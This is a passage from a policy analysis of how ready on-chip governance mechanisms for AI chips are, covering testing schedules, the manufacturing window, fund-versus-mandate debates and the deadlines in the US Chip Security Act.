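Each level depends on a test, and the amount of work needed before the test varies greatly between mechanisms. To take location software from level 4 to level 5, somebody has to hire a team of attackers and move chips across a border, which might take a few months. The same step for a tamper-resistant chip could require a new design, a production run at a chip factory and then the attack. If the attack succeeds, the engineers may have to repeat all three.

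Repeated failures can take up most of the schedule. Suppose two devices are moving from level 4 to level 5, each test takes three months, and each failure leads to nine months of redesign. If the first device has a 90% chance of passing each test, it will need a little over four months on average. If hired attackers defeat the second device in 60% of tests, it will need 21 months on average, and it has a 13% chance of failing four times in a row, which would use up four years before the fifth test.

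Costs vary for similar reasons. A longer redesign adds salary costs, and a new chip needs another production run, while a software team can often fix its mistake and test again the same week. A grade can therefore help with a budget only if it comes with a description of the next test and of what the engineers would have to redo after a failure.

### The closing window

Aarne and colleagues estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become widespread, or five and a half to eight years in total. Ansari compares this with how long a few companies and countries will continue to dominate advanced chip manufacturing. He argues that rules built into hardware are practical only during that period, which may end between about 2032 and 2036, so research has to begin soon.

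The table works backwards from three possible closing dates to the latest date on which development could start.

| Window closes at the start of | Latest start if the work takes 5.5 years | Latest start if it takes 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | Mid-2026 | Start of 2024 |
| 2034 | Mid-2028 | Start of 2026 |
| 2036 | Mid-2030 | Start of 2028 |

Depending on which estimates are right, chip companies either are almost three years too late or have more than three years to spare. The argument is still a good reason to start early, because missing the window could do a lot of harm and starting too soon has only modest drawbacks, but it gives much weaker support for any particular date.

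The argument first assumes that Aarne and colleagues estimated the work correctly. Their estimate of 18 months assumes that leading chip firms do the development, and it has no start date. They published it in 2024, and an author who quotes it in 2026 can easily count the 18 months from then, although little of the work has been done in between. The estimate is also a judgement about a mechanism with no working prototype, and the weapons programmes GAO reviewed overran most when they lacked one.

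The four years for deployment depend on how fast the stock of chips grows. If the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and every new chip has the mechanism, 75% of chips will have it after two years and 94% after four. If the stock doubles every two years, those figures fall to 50% and 75%. But the old chips will still exist. If there were ten million of them, someone who collected 1% would have 100,000 chips without the mechanism, several times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Four years could therefore be more than enough for a rule about most chips but far too short for one that has to cover nearly all of them.

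The window matters more for some rules than for others. An export control works only while the countries that impose it control the supply, so a strong Chinese chip industry would undermine it. Two states that had agreed to limit AI could each fit the agreed mechanism to their own chips, whoever made them. Having few factories to watch would still help, because each state would worry that the other was making chips in secret.

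Governments can also move the closing date. By December 2026, Congress was close to passing the Match Act, which would further restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of the chips themselves. The Dutch toolmaker ASML expects China to account for about 20% of its revenue this year (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Losing access to tools should slow Chinese chipmakers, but restricting chip sales gives their customers more reason to buy from them. The net effect is hard to predict, so neither 2032 nor 2036 is a fixed deadline.

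The argument applies only to mechanisms that need new silicon. Inspections and software on existing chips can skip most of the eight years. Ansari also discusses two developments that could make hardware rules less useful before the window closes: more efficient algorithms, which need fewer chips, and training spread over many sites.

### Did the FlexHEG project meet its prototype target?

The 2024 FlexHEG memo aimed for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. That date has passed, and no published test seems to show that the project met this goal, at least for a device that could resist tampering by its owner.

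The published grades are less helpful than they appear. Barnett and colleagues found no functional prototype of such mechanisms in July 2025, but the project had five months left. Ansari rated them in April 2026, after the deadline, but relied partly on the July grade. Petrie and colleagues' inexpensive demonstration model might count as a prototype, but only for checking rules.

The project therefore probably missed the target for tamper resistance but may have met it for simpler functions. This is uncertain partly because the memo included no test for what counts as "convincing". A target such as "hired attackers with a month and $100,000 fail to extract the key" would have been easy to check.

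Even a clear miss would be only weak evidence against Aarne and colleagues' estimate, because they assumed that leading chip firms would do the work. It would be better evidence about what outside researchers can achieve without those firms.

### From one device to a million

A hand-built prototype can reach level 7, but manufacturers have to mass-produce a mechanism for AI chips at a price customers will pay, and almost every copy has to work.

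The US Department of Defense measures this with a separate scale of ten manufacturing readiness levels. At level 8, a pilot production line works and the maker is ready to begin low-rate production. Level 9 requires successful low-rate production, and level 10 requires full-rate production. Reviewers look at, for example, the supply of materials, the share of units that pass inspection, and whether the cost estimate has held up.

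If the tamper sensor that triggers FlexHEG's self-destruct mechanism gave a false alarm on one chip in a thousand each year, a fleet of a million chips would lose 1,000 working chips a year, worth $30 million at $30,000 each. A cluster of 10,000 chips would lose one about every five weeks, possibly in the middle of a training run.

A small batch of prototypes could not reveal the problem. If twenty devices run for a year without a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 14% a year, at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, the engineers would need about 3,000 devices running for a year with no false alarms. A pilot line could supply that many, but a workshop building prototypes hardly could.

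Commercial readiness is separate from technical readiness. The Australian Renewable Energy Agency measures it with a six-step index that runs from a hypothetical commercial proposition to a "bankable" asset, one that lenders regard as an ordinary investment. The agency meant the index for technologies like solar power, which can work well for years before anyone will finance them. For a governance mechanism, the equivalent questions are who pays for it, who repairs it, and why customers would accept it if, for example, it is a chip that reports on its owner.

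Adoption and technical readiness are separate scales. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes NVIDIA's decision to make some overseas customers use Fleet Intelligence. The decision should greatly increase adoption, but it does not raise the tool's technical level, because no new test has taken place.

### Whether to fund a mechanism or require it

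Ansari advises funding research-stage mechanisms but not mandating them. This is sensible if the danger is a law that nobody can obey. If a government required on-chip compute metering now, for example, manufacturers would probably offer the existing performance counters, and the law would appear to be in force even though any owner could cheat.

The opposite view is that government requirements, or at least public money, raise readiness. Level 7 requires a test in the operational environment, and a chip company has little commercial reason to run one for a device used to police its customers, so a government that waits for level 7 before acting could wait forever. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, makes this argument about location checks. Trade associations want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the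 Act takes effect, which the group calls a Catch-22 because only deployment could provide that validation.

Car emissions are the best-known precedent. In 1970 the US Clean Air Act required cuts of about 90% by the middle of the decade, before carmakers had a proven way to make them. Most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975, although the government postponed the final limits more than once. The mandate had produced a working technology, but a prover could still deceive the verifier. Decades later, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test.

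Government backing can also fail to get a technology adopted. In the 1990s the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while letting the authorities decode them. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, only one commercial phone ever included it. Clipper was voluntary, though, so it is better evidence about promotion than about mandates.

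A law could set a test now and make the requirement start only once a device has passed it. Companies that dislike the requirement would have a reason to fail the test, so the government would have to pay for it and let outsiders run it. This approach would probably suit a mechanism at level 4 or 5, where a prototype exists and the next test is clear. At level 2, nobody knows enough about the device to write a fair test, so a research grant is the better choice.

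A government should not read a low grade as a finding that a mechanism is impossible. NASA's fibre-optic gyroscope was once at level 2. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". A low readiness level would support "untested", but "infeasible" is a prediction that needs a separate argument, such as a physical limit or an attack with no known defence.

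NVIDIA itself was apparently less pessimistic in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, described the company's reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, he said NVIDIA put nothing in writing, and the company did not confirm his account. Even if he is right, NVIDIA's confidence doesn't show that the technology has passed a test. GAO warned about optimistic contractors, who have reason to overstate the readiness of technology they hope to sell. This episode suggests that a company that may be forced to install a technology has reason to understate its readiness.

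### The readiness that the Chip Security Act presupposes

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. By early December, leaders in both chambers had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and Eastland reports that the last senator whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December. Congress had not yet passed the combined bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

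Support for location checks grew for political reasons more than technical ones. The checks were no more mature at the end of November 2026 than at the beginning. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) trace much of the momentum to a scandal over NVIDIA's chief executive and Megaspeed, a Singapore customer accused of supplying restricted chips to China.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) offered a full text of the Act in June. The final version may differ, although Eastland's sources describe the later changes as minimal. The table applies the deadlines in the June text to a law signed at the end of December 2026.

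| Deadline | Date | What the June text provides |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days after enactment | July 2027 | The Secretary of Commerce recommends mechanisms to Congress |
| 270 days | September 2027 | Proposed regulations |
| One year | December 2027 | A final rule, and a mechanism for every covered AI chip sent abroad |
| Two years | December 2028 | A first assessment of stronger mechanisms, repeated annually for three years |
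| Two years after an assessment | December 2030 for the first | The Secretary may require the stronger mechanisms by this date |

The bill of May 2025 set the main deadline at 180 days, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended it to one year that July. Rehman (2026), a critic who says she has no legal experience, points out in her blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the first assessment of stronger mechanisms also moved from one year to two.

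The Secretary could meet the Act's one-year deadline with inspectors even if the software failed every test. A year looks short for a technology at level 4, but the June text accepts methods that need no new technology, such as on-site audits and attestations by a reliable company that it still controls its chips. It also accepts signals exchanged with a trusted landmark server, or other methods that the Secretary finds convincing.

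It is less certain that inspectors would be adequate. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which an owner might see coming, and argues that inspectors should arrive at random or at very short notice. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that, according to MIT Technology Review, the signalling method is the hardest of the named options to evade. It also reports a finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, that this method is the cheapest.

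The deadline seems achievable for signalling that only has to work against a smuggler who leaves the chip sealed. The software has worked on real chips, but it would still have to be tested against hired attackers, fixed and then released to customers. The deadline is not realistic if signalling also has to work against an owner who can extract a chip's key, because protection against that is still at level 2. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, concedes that tamper-proof hardware would probably need much more research. It argues that software is a strong deterrent in the meantime, particularly for large data centres, where a smuggler would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. That is plausible, but if one trick works on every chip of the same model, each additional chip may be much easier to fake than the first.

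The Act does not oblige the Secretary to require new hardware. The June text rules out reading it as a mandate for kill switches, or for location checks that need physical changes to a chip. It also limits the first requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. It does not define "feasible", and whether signalling qualifies could depend on the definition. If a working demonstration is enough, the signalling software was feasible in 2025. If the word means proven against smugglers, the software may not be feasible when the president signs the bill, and a successful attack test in spring 2027 would come too late to change that. Congress could avoid the problem by specifying a test for feasibility, or by having it judged on the date of the final rule.

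The choice of mechanism also determines whether this mandate will raise readiness. If the Secretary asks for signalling, NVIDIA and its competitors will have to build it, and smugglers will test it by trying to defeat it. If every company satisfies the law with audits, location software could still be at level 4 in 2028. Even with signalling, the government will learn about reliability only if companies report failures. The March version of the bill required the final rule to include such reports, but the June version makes them optional.

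For stronger mechanisms, the June text comes close to Ansari's advice, since the government would support research first and decide later whether to require them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* noted that an earlier draft similarly put off invasive measures, such as slowing a chip down, until after a feasibility study. The June text also requires officials to estimate the cost of defeating each mechanism at scale, which would be more useful to a legislator than a readiness level alone.

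This caution could delay widespread use of a stronger mechanism by three years. If the Secretary required the mechanism at the end of 2030 and it took four years to spread, it would be widespread at the end of 2034. If the Secretary instead waited for the last annual assessment, it might not be widespread until the end of 2037, after Ansari's window ends.

According to Infobae, Foster plans to propose a law in 2027 requiring each advanced chip to verify a licence before it could connect. A licence could stop a smuggled chip from working, whereas the Chip Security Act would at most reveal its location. But the licence check is essentially the remote disablement that Ansari rates "requires R&D", so a fixed one-year deadline would be far harder to defend than it is for location software. Foster's bill could instead fund a prototype and an attack test first, then set the requirement's start date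 based on the results.
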